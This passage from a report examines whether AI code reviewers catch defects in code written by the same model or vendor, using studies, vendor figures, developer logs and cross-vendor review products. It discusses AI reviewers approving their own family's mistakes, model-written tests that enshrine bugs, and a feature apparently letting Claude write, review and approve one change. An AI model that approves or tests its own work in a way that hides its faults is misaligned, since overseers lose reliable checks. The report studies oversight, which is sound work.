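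A stronger model from the same family can also improve a review. With Farrag's longest prompt, one vendor's stronger model rejected 3.8% of correct programs, while its weaker model rejected 18.6%. For another vendor, the rates were 9.4% and 18.4%. A team could therefore reduce false alarms without changing vendors.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) lets readers compare a repeated review with one by a smaller model from the same family. The reviewers were three Claude 5.5 models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, each run at three effort settings and able to run code. They examined patches that coding agents had written for the web framework Django, including 55 that passed the usual tests but that the researchers classed as wrong.

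| Reviews | Wrong patches rejected by at least one review |
|---|---|
| Opus at medium effort | 29 of 55 |
| Opus at medium effort and Opus at high effort | 31 of 55 |
| Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort | 34 of 55 |

Adding a Haiku review to an Opus review caught more wrong patches than adding a second Opus review, at less than a tenth of the cost. The correlation between misses was about 0.89 for the two Opus reviews and 0.57 for Opus and Haiku. Two models from one family can therefore miss noticeably different defects, although Opus and Haiku still both accepted 21 of the wrong patches. Haiku also rejected four of 35 correct patches, while Opus rejected two, but up to two of Haiku's rejections may have been verdicts in an unreadable format. Shen and colleagues did not include a reviewer from another vendor, so the experiment does not establish whether one would have helped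 more.

Some of the shared misses may not be blind spots. All 55 patches had failed tests derived from the official fix, but for 32 of them, the original request may not have required the behaviour tested. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the relevant defect. Another reviewer would help in those 111 cases only if it judged the defect more serious. Clearer instructions about when to reject a patch might help just as much.

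Opus also did worse on problems whose official fix it could reproduce from memory. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches when it could recall the whole fix, and 27% when it could recall only part of it. Shen and colleagues suggest that Opus may compare a patch with the fix it remembers instead of checking the code against the request. If so, another vendor's model could make the same mistake, because it may have learned the same public fix.

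Mahmud compared vendors by testing whether reviewers improve when they vote. Five votes from the same model did not help, because all five agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs. A vote among three models from different providers was right 97.4% of the time, the same as the best single reviewer, Claude Haiku 5.5. Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but they rejected anywhere from 2% to 59% of the correct designs. For this task, choosing a reviewer that raised few false alarms mattered more than adding vendors.

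### A measurement fault that looked like independence

Comparisons between vendors can also go wrong because of the software that runs the models. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write tests for Python modules, then planted small defects in the modules and recorded which defects the tests missed. A critic, either the same Claude model or GPT-5.6 Terra, wrote more tests to catch the remaining defects. The result depended on whether the tests caught each defect, not on any model's opinion.

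Most of the apparent benefit of using another vendor's model in the first analysis came from a software fault. GPT caught 217 defects that Claude missed, and Claude caught none that GPT missed (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶), but the software had cut off Claude's longer replies at 16,000 tokens and discarded the incomplete tests. After Otterson corrected the fault and repeated the affected runs, GPT was ahead by only five defects, all in one module, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.06).

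Otterson then ran a better-controlled experiment in which both critics started from the same tests. It covered four modules, with five runs for each. Claude caught an average of 78% of the remaining defects, and GPT caught 17.8 percentage points more (95% interval 3.9 to 34.7). But 39 of GPT's 66 additional catches came from one run in which Claude produced no usable tests, partly because it reached a new, higher limit on reply length. Without that run, the difference was 12.9 points.

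The results for one module look more like a blind spot. The initial tests always missed ten defects, many of them involving small numerical tolerances. Claude caught exactly five in every run, including the three runs in which the software accepted all of its tests. GPT caught all ten in four runs and seven in the other. Running Claude again would probably not have found the other five. However, GPT may have succeeded because it was better at this kind of numerical problem, in which case a more capable Claude model might have found them too.

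## Studies of tests written by the model that wrote the code

A reviewer who reads code has to predict what it will do, and may instead predict what the author intended. Running the code shows what it does, but someone still has to decide what the correct output is. If the model that wrote the code decides this, its misreading of the requirement can end up in both the code and the test.

### The test oracle

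A test oracle is the source of a test's expected answer, such as a person who works it out, a trusted older program or a written requirement. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eistv, 2026) describes finding the correct expected answer as a major bottleneck in automated testing.

Suppose the author model lets tests set the clock of the invoice function, then writes a test:

```python
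from datetime import date, datetime, timezone

def is_overdue(due_date, now):
    return now.astimezone(timezone.utc).date() > due_date

def test_overdue_after_due_date():
    now = datetime(2026, 1, 11, 1, 0, tzinfo=timezone.utc)
    assert is_overdue(date(2026, 1, 10), now)
```

At 1 a.m. UTC on 11 January, it is still 5 p.m. on 10 January in Los Angeles, so a customer there has seven hours left to pay. The test runs every line of the function and uses an input that triggers the fault, so the function returns the wrong answer. The test still passes because the model that wrote the function also wrote that wrong answer into the test as the expected result.

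Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call this a fault-enforcing test, because it will fail as soon as somebody corrects the code. They classify tests by running them on a faulty version and a correct one:

| | Passes on the faulty code | Fails on the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the correct code | weak | fault-revealing |
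| Fails on the correct code | fault-enforcing | invalid |

### Tests written with and without sight of the code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how often models' tests detect faults in model-written code. Five models wrote ten solutions to each of a large set of Python tasks. The researchers kept solutions that failed some, but no more than half, of a trusted set of tests, and for each task chose the one with the least obvious fault. The models then wrote tests. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

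Tests written in a new session from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults. Tests written in a conversation where the faulty program appeared as the model's own earlier reply detected about 14%. The researchers also tried a new session that contained both the description and the faulty program. The table gives the percentage-point drop in detection rate in each case, compared with using the description alone.

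| Model | New session, with the code | Conversation that produced the code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The losses average about 13 points in both columns, so a new session did not help while the model could still see the code. Basing tests on the description as well as the code raised fault detection by only 1.9 points over the code alone.

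Hiding the code probably helps because the tests then have better expected answers. Tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults than the other tests, yet they detected more. Both these tests and those from the original conversation ran at least 95% of the programs' lines on average, so coverage does not explain the difference. Asking the models to reason first or to verify their tests did not eliminate it. With self-verification and the code in view, Claude wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but its fault detection rate was 7.6 percentage points lower.

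Even without seeing the code, the models missed three-quarters of the faults. The researchers had deliberately chosen hard ones, but a model may also misread the same description both when it writes the code and when it writes the tests. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found a similar limit with code from five models. Generated tests detected at most about 30% of the faults, even when the inputs triggered them and the intended behaviour was explicitly described.

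In an earlier study, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave eleven models a task description together with correct or faulty code. The share of correct tests fell from 73.9% with correct code to 47.1% with faulty code. Faulty code misled the models less when they had written it themselves, which suggests that seeing the code matters more than having written it.

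Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, object that Huang and colleagues counted every test that passed on faulty code as misguided, although most such tests also pass on the corrected code. They applied the stricter definition of a fault-enforcing test to 318 Java methods with real bugs. Models given faulty code still wrote more fault-enforcing tests and fewer tests that exposed the bug. For example, one method should return true when two pieces of text have the same characters, but the faulty version returned false if Java stored them as different types. A model given this version wrote a test that expected false.

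Zhao and colleagues improved the tests by having the model describe what the method is meant to do, then write tests from that description with the code removed. This works only if the method's name and surrounding code reveal its purpose. A description derived from the invoice function would probably repeat the mistake about UTC.

### Tests that protect a fault

Many test generators have no description of what the program should do. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), three-quarters of 20 model-based methods for generating expected answers include the program in the prompt.

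Charoosaei and colleagues planted small faults in 145 pull requests from three large Python projects, kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed lines.

| Generated tests | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
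| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Standard tools keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so they would have discarded even the few tests that revealed faults. In one SciPy example, the planted fault made a function's default call raise an error. The generated test passed only if the call raised that error, so it would fail once a developer repaired the function.

Between 83% and 91% of the tests that enforced a fault still did so at the end of the project history the researchers studied. The experiment's conditions were harsh, because the generator was a small model that was given no statement of the intended behaviour. Ma and Eistv found that when models were given requirements and no code, their expected answers agreed more with the requirement than with the program.

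### Model-made and human-made errors

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that model-written tests missed faults in human-written programs much more often than faults in model-written ones. The paper attributes this to tests that focus on typical model errors and neglect typical human ones, such as integer overflow, where a number becomes too large for its storage.

This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that models are worst at finding their own kind of error, because a model can test well for mistakes that models make only sometimes and still miss those it makes consistently. The human faults may also have been harder to detect.

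Generated tests outperformed human-written ones in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), detecting 69% of 29 real Python bugs while the projects' existing tests detected 17.2%. The comparison favours the generated tests because bugs that need a later fix are often ones the existing tests missed. The study also concerns tests written when a developer fixes a bug, and testing for a known bug is easier than finding an unknown one.

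### Reviewers that receive test results or run code

Trębacz and colleagues reported that OpenAI's reviewer improved when it was given both repository access and code execution, so their result does not show how much execution alone contributes. When Farrag gave reviewers only the results of a requirement's own examples, they improved little, if at all.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, tested how much a decisive test result could help a reviewer. Six models reviewed 122 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve software issues. GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the faulty attempts and 62% of the acceptable ones when given an organised but unchecked summary of the evidence. When given the official test results, it rejected all the faulty attempts and none of the acceptable ones. Five of the six reviewers improved on both measures. However, the official tests also determined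 which attempts counted as faulty, so the reviewers had effectively received the answer.

Guo and colleagues then used model-generated tests, keeping only those that failed before the patch because the requested behaviour was missing. A patch that failed such a test was faulty 82% of the time. Patches that passed were acceptable only 30% of the time, about the same rate as for all attempts that changed any code, so a pass was almost no evidence that a patch was acceptable. These figures rest on few cases, because automatic checks settled only 36 of 121 attempts, including some with no code changes.

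Tests written by the agent that produced the patch can be equally weak. In one case, a query option in the Django web framework was supposed to accept only true or false. The agent's patch checked whether the value was in `(True, False)`, and the agent added a test. Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the patch still accepted 1 and failed the official test.

Reviewers that can run code rarely do so. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) had ten models review 1,000 open-source changes that contained bugs later confirmed by people. The agents ran code in only about 8% of their steps. Running code did uncover some bugs that other reviewers missed. For example, Claude Opus 5 built a small test project to prove that a library file was missing from a program's published output. The study did not compare the same agent with and without code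 execution, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Some defects are hard to find without running the code. The four review agents in *CR-Bench* (2026) found none of the memory defects, which usually show up only while a program runs. But a single test run can mislead, because some tests pass and fail unpredictably on unchanged code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends repeating runs before treating a result as evidence.

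Running two versions of a program on the same input can reveal a fault even without an agreed expected output. Farrag compared programs labelled correct with the fixes that reviewers had proposed for them. The original and the fix produced different outputs in 82 cases, and the input was valid in 64 of these. The requirement supported the fix in 57 cases and the original program in two. This kind of comparison cannot expose a misreading of the requirement that both versions share, because their outputs will agree.

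### What other checks share with the author model

The table ranks six other checks by how much they share with the author model, from least to most. The ranking assumes that the author model also writes the formal specification and the properties. A static analyser searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. A property test checks whether the code follows a general rule on many inputs, instead of listing expected answers.

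| Check | What it shares with the author model | How it could miss the invoice fault |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or type checker | the declared types | Comparing two dates is valid in any time zone. |
| Static analyser | the code, but not the author's interpretation | Using UTC matches no faulty pattern. |
| Existing human-written tests | the project's earlier assumptions | No test covers a customer outside UTC. |
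| Human reader | the requirement and the author's explanation | The reader accepts the claim that UTC is correct everywhere. |
| Formal proof | the specification | The specification defines "overdue" by the UTC date. |
| Generated property tests | the weights, and usually the code | The rule "an overdue invoice stays overdue" holds for the faulty function. |

The checks at the top are the most independent but contain the least information about what the customer wanted. In the study by Guo and colleagues, automatically produced evidence about code structure helped reviewers catch missing imports, but with it they caught only 27% of the hardest omissions in a program's logic. Human-written tests reflect more knowledge of a project, but some catch far fewer faults than others. In the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, existing tests caught 59% of the planted faults they could check in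 SciPy but only 16% in pandas.

Human and AI reviewers miss partly different bugs. Human reviewers had missed half of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' open-source set before the changes were merged. Claude Opus 5 found 64% of these, but missed 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. Both can trust a misleading explanation. For one change to the testing tool Selenium, all the models approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description stated what the condition was supposed to do.

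A formal proof covers every input, so it removes the risk of testing the wrong ones, but it shows only that the code meets its specification. If the author model wrote "overdue means the UTC date is later than the due date", the invoice function could have a valid proof and still charge customers early. The proof would be much stronger evidence if someone who knew the billing rules had written the specification independently.

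Zietsman's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pipeline* gives a small example of the value of outside knowledge. Claude reviewed a financial function that broke a market convention and missed the fault in all five runs. An executable example that specified the convention caught it. In an earlier version, comments in the code stated the relevant conventions, and Claude caught every bug. This is weak evidence because the faults were planted in a handful of functions. Human-written examples also need checking. The post presents one as demonstrating a bug in a function that divides lists into pages, but it passes on the code shown.

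Requirements can be wrong, or ambiguous like the angle conditions in the interceptor specification. In one benchmark task that Farrag examined, a program has to find the smallest n for which a given number divides n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The task's example gives 4 as the answer for 5, but 5 does not divide 4!, which is 24. The program labelled correct makes the same kind of mistake, returning 6 for an input of 7, and it passed both the benchmark's tests and Farrag's first audit. Checking the arithmetic eventually exposed the error because the example contradicted the written rule. If the customer had asked for the wrong rule and every example had followed it, the code, tests and proof could all have agreed, and only someone who knew the program's real purpose could have noticed the mistake.

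## Reports and surveys from teams that use AI reviewers

In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored it (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*). The 47% figure does not measure how many of these agents used the same model for both tasks or started a fresh session for the review.

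Most respondents (82%) said that developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, but many of these reviews are shallow. 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. This removes false alarms but cannot reveal defects that the AI reviewer did not flag.

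Few organisations could measure what their AI reviewers miss. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track escaped defects, meaning those that reach production. More respondents (30%) said their organisations track their AI tools' token use, and 24% said theirs track no code review metrics.

The survey may also help explain why teams hand reviews to AI. Half of the respondents said the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown in size. Forty-five percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. That finding also favors the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool.

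### The Claude Code team's review process

Anthropic's Claude Code team, which develops the company's coding agent, has described its own process in detail. According to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. A typical change goes through these steps:

1. Before the pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a simple static analyser). A second agent reviews the diff in a fresh session.
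2. On every pull request, automated checks cover types, packaging and tests on several platforms. Any failure blocks the merge.
3. Several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks those that survive by severity.
4. A separate review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one person or nobody. Some parts of the code always need a person.
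6. A merge queue repeats the automated checks with the change applied to the latest version of the program.
7. Anthropic's employees use the change first, behind a flag that can switch it off. The team then releases it gradually.
8. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems. They can fix a fault, switch off the flag or revert the change, which means removing it from the program.

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) points out that every AI reviewer in this process is Claude. The fresh session and parallel agents have independent contexts but share a model, so their votes can all reflect the same misconception.

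A person always reviews changes to certain parts of the code, including billing, the automatic updater and the files that control automated checks. A human would therefore read the faulty invoice function and might notice the words "for the customer". The team also turns every past incident into a test case for the AI reviewer, and it keeps a change to the reviewer's prompt, tools or model only if the score improves. These cases are especially useful for finding blind spots because the whole process missed them, but they cannot include defects that nobody has noticed yet.

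Teams can also check code by running it. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends property tests partly because a software library generates the inputs, so the edge cases do not reflect the bias of the agent that wrote the code. However, if the same agent writes the rule being tested, the rule can still reflect a misread requirement. Osmani also recommends running the old and new versions of a system on the same inputs, with the old version supplying the expected answers. This is useful when a team rewrites a program without meaning to change its behaviour.

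Osmani reports that in Anthropic's internal tests on generating structured files, using a separate grader to check Claude's work against written criteria raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points. The gain was largest on the hardest problems. The baseline was an ordinary prompting loop, so the written criteria, as well as the separate grader, may account for part of the gain.

More rounds of review do not always help. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds overnight, and the reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink the change. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team also described a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

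### Why fewer reverts do not measure the reviewer

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. These figures suggest that the process as a whole coped with the higher volume, but they don't show how much the AI reviewer contributed.

The share of merged changes that are later reverted can fall while the number of reverts rises. If a team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 50 (5%), then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 60 (3%), the share fell by 40% even though there were 10 more reverts. Splitting work into smaller pull requests can also lower the share without reducing mistakes, because each request has less in it that could go wrong.

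Besides the AI review, better author models, more tests or stricter rules about which changes need human review could also reduce reverts. To isolate the AI reviewer's effect, the team would have to compare similar changes from the same period with and without AI review.

Some faults never lead to a revert because the team can switch off the faulty feature with its flag or correct it in a later change. Nobody would revert the invoice function either until someone noticed that customers west of Greenwich were receiving overdue notices early. A defect that both author and reviewer miss is more likely than most to stay unnoticed, and until someone finds it, the change counts as a success in the revert rate.

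Wang uses revert and incident rates for a narrower purpose. The team wants people to spend less time on review, and it tracks both rates to make sure they don't spend the saved time repairing faults instead. For that purpose, it doesn't need to know which check prevented a fault.

### Figures for Anthropic's review product

Anthropic began selling a version of its reviewer in March 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports results from the company's own pull requests:

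| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pull requests with substantive review comments, before and after | 16% → 54% |
| Pull requests of over 1,000 changed lines with findings | 84%, averaging 7.5 issues |
| Pull requests of under 50 changed lines with findings | 31%, averaging 0.5 issues |
| Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | less than 1% |

The reviewer commented on many changes that had previously received little attention. In one case, it flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer said afterwards they would not have caught the problem.

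None of these figures measures recall, because they do not count defects that the reviewer missed. The last one is also weak evidence of precision, since an engineer who ignores a mistaken comment may not mark it as incorrect. Some findings also concern older code. For TrueNAS, a customer, the reviewer found a bug that kept erasing stored encryption keys, but the bug already existed in code next to the code under review. Such a find is valuable, but it does not show that the reviewer can detect mistakes its own model has just made.

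InfoQ (2026) quotes one user who objected to Claude reviewing code that Claude had written, and an AI researcher, Nir Zabari, who complained that the announcement did not explain why the product was better than other tools. Anthropic's documentation partly answers one of Zabari's questions by explaining that each agent looks for a different class of issue. The agents' findings should therefore vary more than those of identical runs, but all the agents may still lack the same knowledge.

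In March, Anthropic left the approval of code changes to people. In November, it launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review code, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*. A Japanese blog post, *Claudeが「レビューする」だけじゃ終わらないところに、少しひっかかった* by claudenewsjp (2026), describes a related feature, Claude Approvals, which can approve routine changes under rules that a team writes in a file. Under such rules, Claude could write, review and approve the same change.

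### One developer's logs of second-vendor reviews

To see what a second vendor adds, paddo searched the records of a set-up that uses several AI reviewers. Claude reviews each change first, and OpenAI's Codex, xAI's Grok or Google's Gemini may review it afterwards. Claude then checks the second model's findings against the code and discards those it judges wrong. The second models produced 597 reports between 20 September and 27 October 2026, and 51 of these concerned a change that Claude had already reviewed.

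In 45 of the 51 reviews, the second model found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. Claude judged about a quarter of the second models' findings to be wrong. One confirmed bug, which Codex and Grok found separately, made the program count a refund twice after a payment service timed out. Another let one user read another user's files by disguising the slashes in a file path.

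These results show that a single Claude review missed serious bugs. Paddo did not give the same changes a second Claude review, so it is unclear whether another vendor's model was necessary to find them. Earlier experiments suggest that a second Claude review might or might not have found them. Repeating a review with the same model helped a great deal in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues but very little in the one by Shen and colleagues.

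Several limitations that paddo acknowledges weaken the figures further. The Claude reviews ran at medium effort, and developers sometimes added code between the two reviews, so some bugs did not exist at the first review. One large pull request went through many rounds of review and supplied 12 of the 29 reviews with serious findings. paddo suspects that fixes from one round may have introduced bugs that the next round found. The 29 reviews covered only about ten changes. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo checked only a sample.

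Using Claude as the judge adds further uncertainty. If a second model reported a bug that Claude did not understand, Claude might have discarded the report, and the bug would count as a false alarm. Claude could recognise the bugs it confirmed once another model had described them, so a second Claude review might have found some of them. However, a model can recognise a described bug and still consistently fail to notice it alone.

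Repeated runs in paddo's separate benchmark offer better evidence of systematic mistakes. The benchmark has models redo real changes from a production codebase and grades the results with the tests from the original fixes. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol omitted the same instruction to users in all four runs, at effort settings from medium to maximum, and GPT-6.1 Sol omitted it too. Claude Sonnet never omitted it in 80 runs.

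Four failures in a row can also be luck. A model that fails a test half the time will fail it four times running about 6% of the time, so a developer who looks through many tests will find some of these streaks. Chance is a poor explanation for the missing instruction, given Sonnet's 80 runs. But this benchmark tests how models write code, and GPT might notice the omission when reviewing someone else's code. Adding a model from a second vendor also doesn't guarantee that a mistake will be caught, since no model from any vendor passed on one of the changes.

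### Three models scanning the same libraries

Researchers at Echo, a software security company, had three AI models search for security flaws in three widely used open-source projects (Smith, 2026, *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*). The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each model ran once per project, with the same search software and checks on its findings.

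After filtering, the three models had reported 121 distinct flaws. Of these, 100 were each reported by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. Yuval Saggie, a researcher at Echo, concludes that another model will very likely find bugs the first one missed.

However, another run of the first model might do so too. Suppose the projects contain 288 flaws and each run has an independent one-in-six chance of finding each flaw. Three runs would then produce, on average:

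| Flaws reported by | Expected from three such runs | Echo's result |
|---|---|---|
| one run only | 100 | 100 |
| two runs | 20 | 20 |
| all three runs | 1.3 | 1 |

The match shows that three runs of one model could, in principle, produce the same small overlap. It does not prove that chance explains Echo's result, because real flaws vary in difficulty and the models probably did not find equal numbers of them. Echo would have needed to run each model several times to distinguish differences between models from variation between runs.

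In one case, only Claude Mythos found a flaw that lets a 512-byte file crash programs that use one of the libraries. According to Saggie, GLM never opened that part of the code, and GPT examined it while looking for a different kind of attack. On a second run, either model might search other code or consider another attack.

Mistaken findings can also reduce the overlap, because two models are less likely to invent the same flaw than to find the same real one. The models labelled 55 findings as high or critical severity. When Echo tried to exploit them, 31 were as severe as labelled, 11 were much less damaging than reported, and the exploits for the other 13 failed. GLM wrote the exploits for all three models' findings, so a real flaw that GLM could not exploit may have counted as a failure.

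Echo estimates that the runs cost about $303 for Mythos, $30 for GPT and $22 for GLM. A team could repeat the GPT runs about ten times for the price of one set of Mythos runs, but the scan does not show which option would find more flaws.

### Products that pair models from different vendors

A comparison published by GitHub comes closer to the missing control. GitHub tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on ReviewBench, a public benchmark that Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026) introduced. According to Pogorelec, the benchmark contains 219 proposed changes from open-source projects. When a review could cost at most $3, the two models together found 66.2% of the critical bugs, while the best single-model setup found 61.3%.

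Holding the budget constant keeps the mixed pair from doing better merely by doing more work. Mixing vendors reduced the share of missed critical bugs from 38.7% to 33.8%, or by about one-eighth. If the mixed pair caught every bug the best single-model arrangement did, it still missed roughly seven in eight of the bugs that arrangement missed.

The size of the gain is uncertain. If the benchmark contained 100 critical bugs, the difference would be about five bugs. GitHub also used the benchmark to develop its product, which can make the chosen arrangement look better there than on new code. The published figures do not separate code written by either model from other code, so they cannot show whether mixing models helps more when a model would otherwise review its own work.

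GitHub now sells three levels of review that combine several AI reviewers in different ways:

| Level | Reviewers | Estimated share of issues caught | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | four, with a vote on findings | 57% | $0.19 | about 4 minutes |
| Balanced | three, and another that checks findings | 61% | $1.18 | about 4 minutes |
| Max | eight across three models, and another that checks findings | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

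Max catches more than Balanced but costs almost seven times as much. This comparison doesn't show how much using three models helps, because Max also uses more reviewers and was tested on a different sample. GitHub tested the two cheaper levels on 1.4 million pull requests, including external ones, and Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft.

The two more expensive levels include an extra checker that can inspect files outside the change. In one example, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, and the checker found that another file already handled this case.

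GitHub's Rubber Duck reviews an agent's plans and code, always using a different model from the one doing the work. It launched in April 2026 with a GPT-5.4 critic for Claude sessions. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* explains that the critic returns a short list of unsupported assumptions, overlooked edge cases and conflicts with requirements elsewhere in the code. A month later, GitHub (2026) added a Claude critic for GPT sessions and upgraded the critic for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent works without a critic if no suitable second model is available.

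In GitHub's tests, adding the Rubber Duck critic to Claude Sonnet closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus. If Sonnet alone solved 40% of tasks and Opus 50%, for example, Sonnet with the critic would solve about 47.5%. The tests compared Sonnet with a critic to models without one, so they don't show whether a second Sonnet session would have helped as much. GPT-5.4, the model that served as the critic, may also have helped because it was a more capable reviewer than Sonnet, rather than because a different company trained it.

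### The companies' arguments and interests

Several companies that sell separate review tools argue against relying on a coding agent to check its own work. In *AI monocultures* (2026), Itamar Friedman of Qodo, one of these companies, describes the problem as one of monoculture, a farming term for growing a single variety of crop, which one disease can destroy.

Greptile's case depends less on differences between models. Gupta became interested in the question after noticing that the coding agent Devin opened more pull requests than any human user of Greptile, although this total combined Devin's work for many companies. Devin used the same underlying models as Greptile's reviewer, and Gupta compares the two products to "two distinct cars that just happen to have the same engine".

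Gupta's other arguments concern the people who use coding agents. Prompts convey requirements imprecisely, and engineers underestimate how much a prompt leaves out. Engineers check code as they type it, but they can't keep up with the speed at which a model writes. AI also makes mistakes that people would not, such as changing an unrelated line, so engineers are less likely to look for them. These are good reasons to review AI-written code closely, but they do not establish that the reviewer needs a different model. Gupta discloses that Greptile sells an AI reviewer.

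Each company's position fits its business. Greptile can sell a separate reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code, so it benefits if customers believe separate software is enough. Anthropic earns money from both jobs when Claude writes and reviews the code. GitHub offers models from several vendors, which makes combining them a selling point. CodeRabbit benefits when teams buy their reviewer and their coding agent from different companies. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes ship without human review.

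These arguments may be right even when the people making them have a commercial interest. The blogger paddo, who recommends adding a second vendor's reviewer but does not sell one, has not fully tested the advice either. After five weeks of using several reviewers, paddo did not know whether Grok was worth using alongside Codex, and kept it because "I just like that it disagrees".
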